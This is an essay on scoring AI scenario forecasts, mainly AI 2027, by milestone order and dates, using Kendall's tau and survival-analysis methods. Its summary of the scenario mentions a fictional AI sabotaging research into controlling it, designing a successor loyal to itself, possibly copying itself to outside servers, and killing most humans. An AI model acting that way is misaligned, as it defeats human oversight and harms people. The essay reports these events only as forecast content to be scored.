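# Scoring AI scenario forecasts on the order of milestones and on their dates

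## What AI 2027 predicted, and how order and dates can come apart

A scenario forecast is a prediction written as a narrative of one possible future. It gives a month or season for each event in a chain, rather than a single year for some distant capability of artificial intelligence (AI). The forecaster is predicting both the order of the events and their dates, and can be right about one and wrong about the other. A single verdict on the whole scenario doesn't show which part was right.

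The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario forecast, on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the small research group after he left OpenAI. He, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen worked on the scenario full-time, and Romeo Dean worked on it part-time, mainly on computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, as Lifland recounts in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*.

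AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its authors wrote the story forwards, one period at a time, repeatedly asking "what would happen next" until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. Each step therefore grows out of the one before it, so the order of the steps deserves its own score.

### The steps and their dates

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its competitors, as it builds a series of AI systems, Agent-0 to Agent-5. OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is also fictional. The right-hand column below gives the scenario's estimate of how fast OpenBrain improves its algorithms, where 1 is the speed of human researchers without AI.

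| Date | What happens | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Companies sell the first AI agents, which bungle many tasks | |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain builds the largest data centres yet and trains Agent-1, which is very good at helping with AI research | |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 takes over much routine coding; OpenBrain releases it | 1.5 |
| Mid-2026 | China begins to nationalise its AI research and to build one huge data centre | |
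| Late 2026 | A version of Agent-1 at a tenth of the cost upsets the job market for junior programmers | |
| January 2027 | OpenBrain trains Agent-2 and keeps it in-house | 3 |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the model | |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute usefully | 10 |
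| July 2027 | OpenBrain claims artificial general intelligence (AGI) and releases a cheaper Agent-3 | |
| August 2027 | The White House plans for an arms race in superintelligence | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is a superhuman AI researcher | 50 |
| October 2027 | A leak makes Agent-4 public; a committee decides whether to slow down | |

In the scenario, a superhuman coder can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all the thinking involved in AI research. AGI has no agreed definition, but it usually means an AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work.

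The October decision comes about because OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging research into how to control it. Someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company. DeepCent is two months behind. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to itself. Superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives in December 2027. Robots build a new economy in 2028 and 2029, and in mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building its systems, which happens to work, and humans stay in control. AI 2027 presents the race ending as the more plausible of the two and states that the slowdown ending is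 not a recommendation.

AI 2027 is ambiguous about when the superhuman AI researcher arrives. Its table of milestones gives August 2027, but Agent-4, the system that fills this role, appears in the September chapter. A month hardly matters when measuring lateness, but it can affect the order. August is also when the White House realizes what is going on, so a scorer who uses the table's date has no predicted order for the two events.

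By October 2026, only the steps dated up to mid-2026 had come due. The AI Futures Project was also most confident in these steps, because its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI in the scenario speeds up its own development, and forecasting errors compound. During 2027, AI goes from mostly being able to do a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything. The authors thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower than they wrote it, taking anywhere from under three months to five years instead of one year.

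### Milestones, time horizons and AI-driven acceleration

Only the milestones in a scenario can be scored. A milestone is an event defined well enough that one can say whether and when it happened. The theft of Agent-2's weights qualifies, at least if it becomes public, but the grim mood among officials in August 2027 does not.

Much of the timetable up to March 2027 depends on the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. A system with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds four times in five at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. AI 2027 took its trend from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. On METR's figures at the time, the horizon for coding tasks had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since then. Doubling every four months multiplies the horizon by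 eight in a year, compared with a little over three at the older pace. AI 2027 projected that, if the trend kept speeding up, AI systems would by March 2027 complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person years. In the scenario, that is enough for a superhuman coder, though AI 2027 acknowledges high uncertainty about what horizon such a system would need.

After March 2027 the dates depend mainly on AI-driven acceleration, which is how much faster AI progress runs because AI systems help to produce it. A value of 1.5 means that a week of work with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it. The measure covers the whole company, including the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish, so it can be much smaller than the speedup in one employee's work. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates with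 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed, but algorithmic progress only quadruples because coding is just one of the limits on research. About half of AI progress has come from more computing power rather than better software, and in the story computing power keeps growing at its usual rate. When algorithmic progress runs ten times as fast in June 2027, AI progress as a whole is therefore only about five times as fast.

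### Whose dates these are

AI 2027 puts the superhuman coder in March 2027. In a note they added to the foreword in November 2025, the authors explain that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year at publication, and that their medians, the dates by which they gave the event an even chance of having happened, were somewhat later. March 2027 was therefore not quite their best estimate.

The most likely year for an event can come well before the year by which it has an even chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 48% thinly over later decades and "never". The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't reach 50% until 2029, and the forecaster sees a 75% chance that 2027 will end without the event. Forecasts of new technology often have this lopsided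 shape because a project can finish only so early but can be delayed indefinitely.

The way the scenario was written pushes in the same direction. Suppose three consecutive steps each have a 50% chance of taking four months and otherwise take longer. A story that gives each step its most likely length takes twelve months, but if the steps are independent, the chance that all three stay on schedule is one in eight. Lifland describes a related problem on AXRP. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it, although it is slightly more likely than not to happen within two years. Lifland and his coauthors tried to correct for this, and he now thinks they probably did not go far enough.

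When AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Lifland's median was 2031 for AGI and 2030 for the superhuman coder. Alexander explained why the scenario's date differed from Kokotajlo's median in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), the launch post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the project began and moved a year later while it was under way. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested that readers take the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than about four in five of the ways things might go.

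A milestone that arrives later than in the scenario doesn't prove that the forecasters' medians were also too early. If a superhuman coder arrived in June 2029, the scenario's date would be 27 months too early, but Lifland's median would be twelve months too late, assuming "2030" means the middle of that year.

Confusing the median with the modal year also distorts accounts of how the authors have changed their forecasts. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030, about two and a half years later than at publication. Several newspapers compared his new median, or the output of the group's new model, with the old modal year of 2027, which made the change look about a year larger than it was. *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, by the critic Gary Marcus, treats a later date from Kokotajlo as a postponement of the scenario itself, but the dates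 in a published scenario stay fixed while its authors update their forecasts. The authors have since moved their forecasts earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder (the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work) moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Still, Marcus and the newspapers had some excuse. The scenario has the year in its title, and the months in the story carry no probabilities. The authors also wrote that they were aiming for predictive accuracy, and that concrete predictions would let people judge years later who was right. Scoring the story's dates is consistent with that aim, and it measures how far off someone who planned by the text would be. Judging how well Kokotajlo or Lifland forecast requires the probabilities they gave.

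### Four possible results

An invented scenario with four milestones shows how a forecast's accuracy on order can differ from its accuracy on dates. In March 2030, an AI system passes a demanding programming exam. The result wins customers, and in April the maker's yearly sales reach a billion dollars. In May, programmers who fear for their jobs hold a national strike. In June, parliament responds with a law that requires a licence for such systems. The table shows four possible outcomes.

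| Milestone | Predicted | Order and dates right | Order right, dates late | Dates nearly right, order wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | Mar 2030 | Mar 2030 | Mar 2031 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2031 |
| Sales | Apr 2030 | Apr 2030 | Jun 2031 | May 2030 | Sep 2031 |
| Strike | May 2030 | Jun 2030 | Sep 2031 | Apr 2030 | Jun 2031 |
| Law | Jun 2030 | Jul 2030 | Dec 2031 | Mar 2030 | Mar 2031 |
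| Average miss | | half a month | 15 months | 2 months | 15 months |

The "order right, dates late" and "both wrong" columns have the same average miss, so a score based only on dates would rate the two forecasts equally bad. But where the order held, the forecast's explanation may well be right even though events came later than predicted. The exam could have brought in the customers, and the strike could have led to the law. Where the order reversed, Parliament acted three months before the strike that was supposed to provoke it, so the explanation fails. It also fails in the column with nearly right dates, even though the average miss there is only two months.

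Checking the order of milestones tests a scenario's claims about which milestones depend on others. In AI 2027, the superhuman coder comes before the superhuman researcher because automated coding lets OpenBrain produce the training exercises that teach Agent-3 the judgement it lacks about which experiments to run. If AI systems acquired that judgement while people still had to write the code, this account would be wrong, whatever year it happened. A correct order is weaker evidence for the account than a wrong order is against it, because two unrelated events would occur in the predicted order half the time by chance.

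Dates test claims about speed. For each stage after the superhuman coder, the AI Futures Project first estimated how long the step would take if only humans worked on the software, then shortened it to account for help from AI. In its table, the step from coder to researcher takes five months, the next step to a vastly superhuman researcher takes three, and the last step to superintelligence takes one. If AI speeds up the work less than the project assumed, the gaps will be longer but the order will stay the same. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that reality is moving 70–90% as fast as predicted. That estimate is about speed and doesn't establish whether the events are coming in the right order.

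The two tests are not wholly independent. The order could be reversed with nearly right dates only because the invented milestones were a month apart. If they had been a year apart, errors of a few months could not have changed the order. In AI 2027, the steps for 2025 and 2026 are several months apart, but from January to October 2027 something important happens almost every month, so small timing errors could change the order of the later steps without affecting the order of the earlier ones.

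Uneven delay damages a forecast more than uniform delay because it can change the order of milestones as well as their dates. Suppose AI research after April 2025 had run at half the predicted speed. Agent-2, due in January 2027, would arrive in October 2028. If everything else in the story slowed down equally, China would still steal it a month or two later. But spies do not work at the pace of AI research. If the theft still happened in February 2027, they would get Agent-1, because Agent-2 would not exist for another twenty months.

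## Turning a narrative into milestones that can be ordered

Several people have broken AI 2027 into separate predictions, and their lists differ. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores 15 numerical predictions for 2025. An independent tracker follows 53 predictions, and Metaculus, a website where people forecast the answers to set questions, lists 16 questions on the scenario. The choice of milestones determines which pairs are compared, so it can decide the score. In May 2025, within weeks of the scenario's publication, an earlier tracker claimed "100% accuracy" for it. That July, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) objected to the items used to calculate that figure.

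### The procedure

The scorer starts with the scenario's dated events and keeps those whose beginning an outsider could observe. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out that "aligned", as a description of a model, "is a claim, not a measurement", so no one can give the month in which a model became aligned. Other milestones are hard to date because they are secret. In the scenario's January 2027, OpenBrain restricts knowledge of what Agent-2 can do, and only an inner circle, a few dozen officials and Chinese spies have it. If a real company did the same, outsiders would learn of the milestone months late or never. The scorer should therefore use the date of disclosure for every milestone of this kind.

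*AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a collection of draft questions, flags some that may be impossible to resolve. It suggests a "resolution council" to settle these by judgement. Council members could agree that something had happened but disagree about its date, which is also needed to put milestones in order.

The list of milestones should also leave out anything that was already true in April 2025. In the scenario, for example, OpenBrain has a written document of rules for its models. The AI Futures Project concedes that this was already true when it published the scenario and was an easy prediction.

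The scorer should then set thresholds and date windows before looking at outcomes. AI 2027 describes models as "frequently" updated, and the AI Futures Project judged that this had come true because companies were releasing models more often. A reader objected that the project had never defined the word, and that he had expected retraining every day or week. A numerical threshold would have prevented the dispute. Anyone who draws up a list in October 2026 already knows the outcomes of many predictions, so the safest thresholds are the scenario's own numbers. Where the scenario gives no number, someone who hasn't followed the news should set the threshold.

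Many of the scenario's dates are vague, so a convention is needed to turn them into windows. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* calls "mid-2025" fairly ambiguous. A simple convention counts January to April as early in the year, May to August as the middle and September to December as late. If the windows for two milestones overlap, the scenario has not predicted their order.

The scorer also has to decide whose achievement counts. OpenBrain is fictional, so the AI Futures Project used OpenAI's figures to grade its revenue and valuation. Counting the first company to reach a milestone works in most cases, but it can fail when one milestone is supposed to cause another. If one company signs a defence contract and a different company dismisses staff, the two events are little evidence of whether such contracts lead to dismissals.

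A milestone's definition should leave out details that the authors added only to make the story concrete. Lifland told AXRP that they filled in many details they thought individually unlikely, and put the probability of the particular goals they gave the AI at perhaps 10% or 20%. The AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* specify the defence contract's legal form and priority rating, then add that the authors are not at all confident in this way of financing the work. The milestone should therefore be a direct contract of any form.

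Once the list of milestones is fixed, the scorer marks each pair as an asserted dependence, a mere order of telling, or unranked. A pair is an asserted dependence if the scenario presents the earlier event as helping to bring about the later one. It is a mere order of telling if one event comes first in the story but has no stated connection to the other. All other pairs are unranked. The scorer separates the first two because a narrative has to put every event in some chapter. If two events happen in the reverse order, this counts against the scenario's explanation when the pair was an asserted dependence, but when it was a mere order of telling, it may show only that two unrelated developments moved at different speeds.

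Pairs of milestones that can only happen in one order have to be excluded from scoring. A model can't reach 85% on a test before it reaches 70%, so a forecaster deserves no credit for predicting that sequence. If such pairs were counted, a list with many steps on the same scale would look accurate even if everything else in it was wrong.

A milestone that has not happened by the day of scoring stays on the list as censored, meaning the scorer knows only that its date is later than that day. It can still be compared with milestones that have happened. If the Pentagon has signed its contract and no superhuman coder exists, the contract came first, regardless of when the coder arrives. Two censored milestones can't be compared yet. A censored milestone isn't necessarily late, since in October 2026 a milestone forecast for late 2026 could still happen on time.

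### The milestones in AI 2027

Fourteen milestones from the scenario cover capability, money, jobs, security and politics. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems from real software projects, and Cybench is a set of hacking problems. Annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, or a similar projection from recent sales. Research uplift means AI-driven acceleration of algorithmic progress.

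| Milestone | Counts as reached when | Predicted window |
|---|---|---|
| Little-used computer-use assistants | A company sells an assistant that operates a computer, but few people use it | Mid-2025 |
| Coding test | An AI agent scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 |
| $500B valuation | Investors value the leading AI company at $500 billion | June 2025 |
| $18B revenue | The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | End of 2025 |
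| Good at hacking | A model scores 85% on Cybench | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Direct defence contract | The US Department of Defense contracts directly with the leading company | Late 2026 |
| Junior software jobs hit | Openings for junior programmers fall by a percentage fixed in advance | Late 2026 |
| $55B revenue | The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $55 billion | Late 2026 |
| 1.9x research uplift | AI makes the company's algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast | End of 2026 |
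| Able to survive outside | Testers judge that a model might copy itself to other servers and keep running there | January 2027 |
| Superhuman coder | An AI does any coding task of the company's best engineer, faster and more cheaply | March 2027 |
| Safety sympathisers sidelined | A company removes staff from its main project because of their concern about AI safety | May to July 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | An AI does the same for all the thinking in AI research | August or September 2027 |
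| Decision whether to slow down | Government and company decide together whether to stop using the best model | October 2027 |

Several of these windows needed a judgement. The $500 billion valuation and the two revenue figures come from the numbers behind the story, which the AI Futures Project reported when it graded the scenario's predictions for 2025; they don't appear in the story. The project dates the $55 billion only to 2026. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, one of the scenario's supplements, expects the leading company to reach an annualised $50 billion by the end of that year, so late 2026 is the natural reading.

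The hacking window is wide because the story describes Agent-1 as "a good hacker" in late 2025, while the AI Futures Project dates the Cybench score to early 2026. A scorer who required a model almost as good as the best human hackers would have to use February 2027, when Agent-2 reaches that level.

The scenario gives two dates for the superhuman coder. The March chapter and the list of milestones both put it in March 2027, but the July chapter mentions "OpenBrain's automated coder from January". March has better support. If the January date were used, the superhuman coder and the model able to survive outside the company would become an unranked pair.

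The window for sidelining staff runs to July because, in the story, a rule introduced in May requires everyone working on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. Some people sympathetic to AI safety lose their places because officials fear they might become whistleblowers.

The training dates make poor milestones. Dean's schedule has Agent-1 training until February 2026, but in the story OpenBrain finishes training it in late 2025. The schedule also has Agent-3 training from March to August 2027, although Agent-3 is already a superhuman coder in March. The AI Futures Project itself calls "finishes training" a misnomer for models that a company keeps updating. A test result or public release is easier to date.

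Two milestones remain hard to observe even with a threshold. The scenario has no number for how few people use the early assistants, so the scorer has to set one. Nobody can measure research uplift directly, so it has to be estimated. The AI Futures Project later lowered its estimate of the early-2025 uplift, and a lower starting estimate can delay when the same company appears to reach an uplift of 1.9.

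### Which milestones depend on which

The asserted dependencies form a partial order, meaning that some pairs of milestones are unranked. Each arrow below runs from a milestone to one that it helps bring about in the story.

```
coding test → 1.9x uplift → superhuman coder
            → superhuman AI researcher → decision whether to slow down
coding test → junior software jobs hit
1.9x uplift → able to survive outside
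good at hacking → able to survive outside
defence contract → safety sympathisers sidelined
defence contract → decision whether to slow down
```

The longest chain is the scenario's account of AI speeding up its own development. OpenBrain's early gains in research speed come from automated coding, which the benchmark score stands in for. Agent-1 then helps produce Agent-2, and thousands of copies of Agent-2 help find the new methods behind Agent-3, the superhuman coder. The safety team also worries that Agent-2 might survive outside the company, partly because it can hack into servers, which is why there is an arrow from hacking.

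The arrows from the late 2026 defence contract are easier to miss, but they lead to two of the story's most important political events. One of the contract's terms is the clearance rule that pushes out safety sympathisers. In October 2027 the government amends the contract to set up the committee that decides whether to slow down.

Other connections only look like dependences. Coding and hacking ability come from the same training exercises, so neither has to precede the other. The defence contract covers cyber work, but the story doesn't present Agent-1's hacking skill as the reason for it. Automation makes losing staff in May 2027 less damaging to OpenBrain, but the clearance rule could have removed them even if there had been no superhuman coder. A stricter or looser reader could draw some of these arrows differently, so it would help to have two people mark the pairs separately and count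 only the dependences that both mark.

Four milestones have no arrows: the little-used assistants, the valuation and the two revenue figures. No capability in the story depends on a particular amount of revenue, although OpenBrain needs a great deal of money to pay for its data centres.

Fourteen milestones make 91 pairs. Ten of these pairs are unranked because their windows overlap. Another four have an order fixed by definition, or nearly so. Revenue has to pass $18 billion before it reaches $55 billion. A system that can do any coding task would also pass a coding test, so passing the test can hardly come after the superhuman coder or the superhuman researcher.

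The fourth is the pair of superhuman coder and superhuman AI researcher, which seems central to the scenario. By the AI Futures Project's definitions, a superhuman researcher can already do everything a superhuman coder can, because coding is part of AI research. The two milestones could therefore arrive together, but the researcher could not come first. To test the claim that AI learns to judge which experiments to run through automated coding, a scorer needs a separate milestone for that judgement. The scorer could use the scenario's own scale, which puts Agent-2's research judgement at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists.

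That leaves 77 pairs. The later milestone depends on the earlier one, directly or indirectly, in only 13 of them. The order of the other 64 comes only from the order in which the narrative presents the events. A score that treats all 77 pairs alike therefore mostly measures which chapter each event appeared in.

### The existing lists

The tracker with 53 predictions is run by someone in Hamburg who helps organisations adopt AI and has no connection to the people who wrote AI 2027. Each prediction has its own page with the original claim, the evidence for and against it, links to sources and a note of what would change the verdict. AI agents gather the evidence, at first monthly and now weekly, and the owner approves every change of status by hand. In a count he published in 2026, 14 predictions were confirmed, 3 ahead, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 emerging and 9 not yet testable. He adds up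 the first three groups to get 27 of 53, or 51%.

This is careful work, and the individual pages may contain the dates that a scorer needs, but the labels leave them out and so often can't show whether events happened in the predicted order. Suppose a scenario has a contract in January and a law in June. If the contract comes in March and the law in September, both are behind and the order is right. If the contract slips to December, both are still behind, but the order is reversed. The order is also unclear if the contract is behind and the law is ahead, because either could have come first. The labels guarantee the predicted order only when the earlier event is ahead and the later one is behind. "Confirmed" is even less informative, since it doesn't show whether the event was early or late.

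*Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades a similar forecast from 2024, has the same limitation. It rates the growth of investment as "On track (exceeded)", which shows that investment ran ahead of the forecast but not which other events it overtook. It sensibly marks the claim that AI would do an AI researcher's work by 2027 as open, with 18 months left.

The Metaculus series covers AI capabilities, the race between countries and government oversight, and the AI 2027 team gave input on the questions. A forecasting site has to state in advance what would settle each question, so someone other than the scorer has already fixed the thresholds. This makes the series a better starting point than a list written afterwards. But when questions ask only whether something will happen by a deadline, two yes answers don't show which event came first unless the scorer looks up the dates.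 Conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, come closer to testing whether the first depends on the second. Metaculus lists nine questions in *Conditional Trees: AI Risk*, which is separate from its AI 2027 series.

Another weakness of the 15 predictions that the AI Futures Project graded is that seven are about computing power. The project averaged within categories so that those seven would not dominate its estimate of speed. They would dominate a comparison of order even more, because 77 of the 105 possible pairs include at least one of them. Anyone scoring order should choose one or two milestones per subject, or give each subject a fixed share of the weight.

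### Milestones that spread over months

Adoption and job loss build up gradually, unlike the signing of a contract, so their place in the order depends on the threshold chosen. AI 2027 describes the damage to employment at three points. In late 2026 the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil. By July 2027 companies have nearly stopped hiring new programmers, and by October AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024. Job loss comes before the superhuman coder if the threshold is the turmoil, and after it if the threshold is the near-halt in hiring. If the threshold is a quarter of remote-work jobs, job loss also comes after the superhuman AI researcher and falls in the same month as the decision whether to slow down.

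The actual date of a milestone also depends on the threshold. Suppose openings for junior programmers have fallen 10% by March 2027 and 30% by December, and a superhuman coder arrives in July. The table lists the damage to junior jobs before the coder. These events match the predicted order if the threshold is 10%, but reverse it if the threshold is 30%.

Revenue has a similar problem even though its thresholds are exact dollar figures, because the dates and order depend on how revenue is measured. Dean projects revenue of $14 billion for calendar year 2025, $45 billion for 2026 and $140 billion for 2027. If revenue over the previous twelve months grows steadily between those points, it passes $18 billion around March 2026 rather than at the end of 2025. It passes $55 billion in early March 2027, after the model that might survive outside the company and at about the same time as the superhuman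 coder. In the scenario, annualised revenue reaches $55 billion before both.

A scorer can deal with a gradual milestone by fixing one threshold beforehand and then repeating the comparison with a lower and a higher one. If the result for a pair changes, the pair should count as unranked. A more cautious method treats the milestone as an interval, from its lowest threshold to its highest, and ranks it only against events outside that interval, which leaves fewer pairs to score. In AI 2027, the three descriptions of job loss stretch from late 2026 to October 2027, so job loss could not be ranked against any of the five 2027 milestones in the table, only against the five that begin in 2025.

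## Measuring how well the predicted order matched the actual one

The scorer first marks which pairs of milestones the scenario ranks, then counts how many of them are concordant and how many are discordant. A pair is concordant if its two milestones happened in the predicted order, and discordant if they happened in the reverse order. Kendall's tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the number of pairs compared. It equals 1 when the whole order was right and −1 when the order was exactly backwards, and random guessing gives 0 on average. Kendall (1938) proposed it in *A new measure of rank correlation* for comparing any two rankings of the same objects, so it can be used for forecasts without changes.

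### Kendall's tau by hand

Suppose a scenario predicts five milestones in the order A, B, C, D, E, and they happen in the order A, C, B, D, E. Five milestones make ten pairs.

| Pair | AB | AC | AD | AE | BC | BD | BE | CD | CE | DE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the predicted order? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Nine pairs are concordant and one is discordant, so tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. The share of pairs in the right order is 90%, not 80%, because that share equals (tau + 1) / 2.

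Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003) point out in *Comparing Top k Lists* that the number of discordant pairs equals the number of swaps between neighbours needed to turn one order into the other. Here, swapping B and C once is enough.

A random order of five milestones has about a 4% chance of scoring a tau of 0.8 or better. Five milestones can happen in 120 different orders. One of these has no discordant pairs, and four have exactly one, because there are four pairs of neighbours to swap, so 5 of the 120 orders score at least 0.8. Nine more have two discordant pairs, which gives a tau of 0.6, so the chance of scoring 0.6 or better is 14 in 120, or about 12%. Kendall worked out his chance distribution in the same way, by comparing one ranking with every possible ranking.

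### Why not Spearman's correlation

Spearman's correlation, the other common measure, uses the position of each milestone instead of pairs. The scorer takes the difference between each milestone's predicted and actual position, squares it, and adds up the squares. With *n* milestones and a sum of squares *S*, the correlation is 1 − 6*S* / (*n*³ − *n*). It also runs from −1 to 1. Because of the squaring, one milestone far out of place lowers the correlation more than several slightly out of place.

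| Actual order | Discordant pairs | Kendall's tau | Sum of squares | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, D, E | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.9 |
| C, B, A, E, D | 4 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.5 |
| E, A, B, C, D | 4 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.0 |

The last two orders have the same tau, but Spearman's correlation is much lower for the one in which E jumps from last place to first. Someone who thinks one gross error discredits a scenario more than several small ones might prefer Spearman's correlation for this reason. But the length of the jump depends on the list. E moves four places only because the scorer chose to put four other milestones before it, and adding a few more would lengthen the jump without changing anything about E. This affects tau too, but it affects Spearman's correlation more because that measure squares the differences in rank.

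The two measures usually agree closely, and StatsRef's *Rank correlation* recommends Kendall's tau because its chance distribution is simpler. A stronger reason to prefer tau for scenarios is that Spearman's correlation needs a position for every milestone, and a milestone that hasn't happened yet doesn't have one. With tau, the scorer can leave out the pairs whose order isn't known yet and keep the rest.

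### Ties and unranked pairs

A scenario often leaves some pairs unranked because their date windows overlap. Suppose the scenario puts C and D in the same month, and the five milestones again happen in the order A, C, B, D, E. Eight pairs are now concordant, one is discordant, and the tenth, C and D, is unranked. *Concordance*, Therneau and Atkinson's guide to their statistical software, lists several versions of tau that treat such a pair differently. Each version divides the same difference, 8 − 1 = 7, by a different quantity.

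| Version | Divide by | Result | Result if all nine ranked pairs were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | all 10 pairs | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Tau-b | the square root of 10 × 9 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Gamma | the 9 ranked pairs | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Gamma is a better choice here than tau-b, the version many statistical packages compute. Tau-b treats the two rankings symmetrically, which makes sense when neither is the truth, but here one is a forecast and the other is what actually happened. With tau-b, a forecaster who declines to rank C and D loses points even if every order they did predict was right. Gamma leaves such pairs out, which fits the definition of tau as a difference divided by the number of pairs compared. Its weakness is that a forecaster who ranks only the safest pair gets a perfect 1, so the number of ranked pairs should be reported next to the score. The scorer can also leave out a pair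 that the scenario did rank if both milestones happen on the same day or the sources only give the same month for both.

A tied pair is different from an unranked one. If C is tied with D, and D with E, then C is tied with E. *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances* (Brandenburg, Gleißner and Hofmeier, 2011) explains that this doesn't hold for unranked pairs in a partial order. In AI 2027, job loss treated as an interval can't be ranked against either the superhuman coder or the decision whether to slow down, but the scenario clearly puts the coder before the decision. Software that expects ties would have to give all three the same rank and would lose that prediction, so counting from a list of pairs is safer.

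*Computing Distances Between Partial Rankings* (Bansal and Fernández-Baca, 2008) restates two definitions of the distance between rankings that contain ties. The first counts the discordant pairs and adds a penalty, between 0 and 1, for every pair tied in only one of the rankings. The second, the Hausdorff distance, also counts the discordant pairs, but adds either the number of pairs tied only in the first ranking or the number tied only in the second, whichever is larger. In the example with C and D, the first distance is 1 with no penalty and 1.5 with a penalty of a half, and the Hausdorff distance is 2. Fagin et al. (2006) proved that several such distances stay within constant multiples of one another, so the choice hardly matters for very long rankings. It matters more with five milestones, where a factor of two is the difference between one mistake and two. For scenarios I would set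 the penalty to zero, since the forecaster made no claim about the order of a pair they left tied.

### Milestones that have not happened yet

A survival study usually ends while some patients are alive, so nobody knows how long those patients will live. Medical statisticians have a standard measure for such cases, Harrell's concordance index, which is the share of comparable pairs that a prediction puts in the right order. The index goes back to *Evaluating the yield of medical tests* (Harrell, Califf and colleagues, 1982). According to *The Concordance Index Decomposition* (Alabdallah, Ohlsson and colleagues, 2022), a pair is comparable only if the earlier of the two recorded times is an actual event, which is also the rule for censored milestones.

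Suppose A, B and C have happened, and D and E have not. The scorer can judge the three pairs among A, B and C, and the six pairs that combine one of them with D or E, since D and E must come later. That makes nine of the ten pairs, with only the order of D and E still open. If the actual order was A, C, B, eight of the nine pairs are right, and tau so far is 7/9, or 0.78.

Milestones in a scenario are easier to put in order than deaths in a medical study. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) has an example with five patients in which only six of the ten pairs are comparable, because observation of some patients stopped before others died. Milestones normally share one cut-off, the day of scoring, but a milestone that depends on late statistics has an earlier one. If the latest figures on job openings run to August, and a company signed a defence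 contract in September, nobody can yet tell whether openings fell below the threshold before or after the contract.

A scorer can mark a pair as discordant as soon as the milestone predicted to come later has happened and the other has not, without waiting for either predicted date. AI 2027 puts the superhuman AI researcher in August or September 2027 and the decision whether to slow down in October. If a government and a company made that decision in November 2026, before any such researcher existed, the order would already be wrong nine months before the first of the two dates. A measure of lateness would show no error at that point, because neither milestone would be late yet. The pair would stay discordant whatever happened afterward.

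While some pairs are still open, giving a range for the final tau is more useful than guessing their order. Brandenburg and colleagues define two distances for an incomplete order, one for its most favourable completion and one for its least favourable. Once A, C and B have happened, in that order, the final tau will be 0.8 if D comes before E and 0.6 if E comes first. If only A has happened, the scorer can judge four pairs, all predicted correctly, so tau so far is 1, but the final value could still be anything from −0.2 to 1.

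Fagin and colleagues faced a similar gap when they compared search engines. If one engine has two pages in its top ten and the other has neither, nobody knows how the second engine would have ordered them. They suggest a penalty of 0 for such a pair as the optimistic choice and one half as the neutral choice. *The C-index Multiverse* (2025) describes survival analysis software that estimates a missing date from other patients' records, then gives the pair partial weight. A scorer of scenarios has no large group of similar milestones to estimate from, so the missing date would be the scorer's own forecast.

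### Which pairs should count most

So far every pair has counted equally. A scorer could also weight each pair by the predicted gap between its two milestones, or count only the pairs in which, according to the scenario, one milestone helps cause the other. Suppose the scenario dates A to January 2030, B to July 2030, C to August 2030, D to January 2031 and E to January 2032. A helps cause B, which helps cause C, while D and E have no causal connection to any other milestone. The table gives tau for two mistakes.

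| Mistake | Equal weights | Weighted by predicted gap | Causal pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C swap places | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
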